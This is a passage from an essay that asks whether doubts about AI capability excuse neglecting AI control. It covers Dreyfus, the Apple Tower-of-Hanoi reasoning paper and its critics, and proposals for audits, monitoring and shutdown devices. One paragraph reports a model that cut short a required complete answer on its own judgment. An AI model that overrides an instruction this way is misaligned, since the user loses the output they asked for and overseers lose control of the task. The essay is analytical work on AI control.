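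Etzioni later did better by proposing that people watch for abilities that would warn them general AI was near, like canaries in a coal mine. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists these warning signs, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. One of these versions, named after Terry Winograd, requires a program to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Anyone who wants to postpone work on control needs a list like this. But language models now pass the Winograd test and driverless taxis carry paying passengers, so by Etzioni's own method, work on control should start now.

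### What became of the old limits

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that significant progress on chess, hard mathematics, translation and the recognition of distorted patterns would have to wait for a different kind of computer. As of late 2026, digital computers do all of these things well, so his claim has failed. Lighthill was also wrong to think that money spent on speech recognition was wasted and that reading handwriting was out of reach. In a statement to the US Senate, Russell wrote that trained networks had reached roughly human level in speech recognition, translation and recognizing objects in images. The systems have improved a good deal since then.

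AI has passed more recent limits too. In 2016 the Stanford panel wrote that each application of AI needed years of specialized research and its own careful construction. That was true at the time, but a single language model now translates, writes programs and answers questions about medicine.

Dreyfus's other claim, that explicit rules would never be enough, has held up better. Russell described how engineers build the systems that work by starting with a network that has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and making quintillions of small changes to them until the network does well on a vast collection of examples. Nobody writes a rule for telling a playpen from a writing pen. Stager and Martinez, who are otherwise hard on Dreyfus, credit him with seeing that much human skill is tacit and very hard to spell out. They add that this is a criticism of the symbolic programs of his day,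 and that it is disingenuous to use it against today's systems. The success of networks does not prove that a symbolic program could never have done the same, since most researchers stopped trying. Lighthill's warning about Winograd's blocks has survived in a similar way, because nobody extended that method to the wider world and people used a different method to deal with it.

The part of Dreyfus's case that held up matters for control, though he never used it that way. According to Russell, earlier AI systems were mostly predictable, and designers could usually tell in advance whether a change would help. Designers of trained networks often can't tell. If Dreyfus was right about rules, McCarthy was waiting for a kind of understanding that would never come.

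Searle's question is still open, and better machines may never settle it, because he allowed from the start that a machine could behave perfectly without understanding anything.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reopened the argument about ability by testing reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

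The models did well up to a point and then failed almost completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but the models began to fail at about 8. Near that point they also wrote less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not help. Errors did not follow difficulty in any simple way. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before the fiftieth move with 12, and it managed only about 4 moves in a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning, though they conceded that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning.

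Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests for the failures Apple had reported. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travelers and a boat that holds three, but Apple had scored the models as failing it. The Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers but almost no searching, since the right move is always easy to find. This makes its difficulty different from Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he acknowledged that he had run only a few trials.

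Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, but his objections explain less of the models' failures than he claimed. By his own estimate, each move takes about 10 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The solution for 8 disks would take about 2,500 tokens, and the models had room for 64,000. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi also appear in many textbooks, so a model could write one from memory. And the short river-crossing puzzle that Claude failed does have a solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) later still left open whether such tests measure competence or "merely expose interface limitations".

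Lawsen's comment is itself relevant evidence, because a language model wrote most of its technical argument about whether such programs can reason. Lawsen thanked the model, Claude Opus, for "doing the bulk of the writing" and said it deserved to be first author. Sixty years earlier, in 1965, Dreyfus had thought that no digital computer could handle ordinary language.

The Apple group drew no conclusion about control, but Tech Brew noted in *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) that the industry had staked its hopes of superintelligence on this ability to reason. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" to language models, though he saw a weakness in it. A few days later, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he cited a programming test on which the models solved none of the hard problems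 once the testers had excluded any the models might have seen before. The programmer Simon Willison was less impressed. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025), he considered the puzzles a more thorough version of the many trick questions that already exposed failings in language models.

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones Apple tested, so the 8-disk result doesn't establish a ceiling. Even a real ceiling would have been a poor reason to stop worrying about control. A system that makes 100 correct moves and then an illegal one, at a point its supervisor can't predict from the difficulty of the task, is harder to supervise than one that fails at once. Wiener said in 1959 that chess machines would go very wrong when they went wrong.

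Lawsen quotes a model that stopped early "to avoid making this too long", although the task was to give the complete list of moves. He calls this a reasonable engineering decision, and for a puzzle it may be. But if his explanation is right, the model was able to follow the instruction and judged it better not to. Neither he nor the Apple group discussed this as a matter of control, because both were arguing about whether the models could reason.

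### Sceptics who do discuss control

People can doubt what machines can do and still take the question of control seriously. Marcus, who has criticized language models for years, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more systematic case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations need time to rearrange their work around it. They also doubt that any machine will become too intelligent to control. But they discuss how to control the machines that people do build, with audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a system may do, and devices that shut it down when something fails. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of many people's jobs.

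Someone more worried can reply that even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, the company that builds a system can use it immediately to help design the next one. Good and Minsky both described that possibility in the 1960s. Limits and audits also work only while the people in charge can tell what the system is doing. Here the question of what machines can do is legitimately part of the question of control, because more capable systems may need stronger controls. Narayanan and Kapoor use their forecast to choose among controls, whereas Dreyfus used Simon's failed forecasts in 1972 to avoid discussing control.

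Another current dispute, which Bushell compares with Lighthill's doubts, is whether AI is a real technological leap or a financial bubble. The answer matters to investors, but a fall in share prices would not switch off any system already in use, and a company short of money might well spend less on safety.

The people who build the systems have also changed what they say. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Two months later hundreds of people, including the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No one in a comparable position signed anything like it in the 1970s, when the group at Lake Como left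 its list of dangers in an unpublished outline. Some critics suspect the companies of advertising, since a product that might end civilization must be powerful. That suspicion about motives may be fair, but it doesn't show that the danger is any smaller.

### Does talk of control crowd out present harms?

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that talk of losing control to machines distracts people from holding companies responsible for what they already do. When the pause letter appeared, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, objected that it dwelt on imaginary future minds. They wanted attention on companies' current practices, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands.

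This complaint has the same form as the displacement claim and needs the same kind of evidence. Some harms clearly belong to both subjects. Russell's favorite example of a machine with the wrong objective is the program that chooses what people see on social media. Its owners tell it to maximize clicks, and he argues that it learns to change users' tastes to make the users easier to predict. He blames such programs for much of the world's political trouble, which goes further than the evidence. But if the mechanism is real, it is both a present harm and a failure of control, much like Wiener's bottle factory.

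Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint in 2025, in three survey experiments in which people read headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that the two concerns do not compete in readers' minds, but it doesn't settle whether they compete for research grants or for the limited time legislatures can give to AI.
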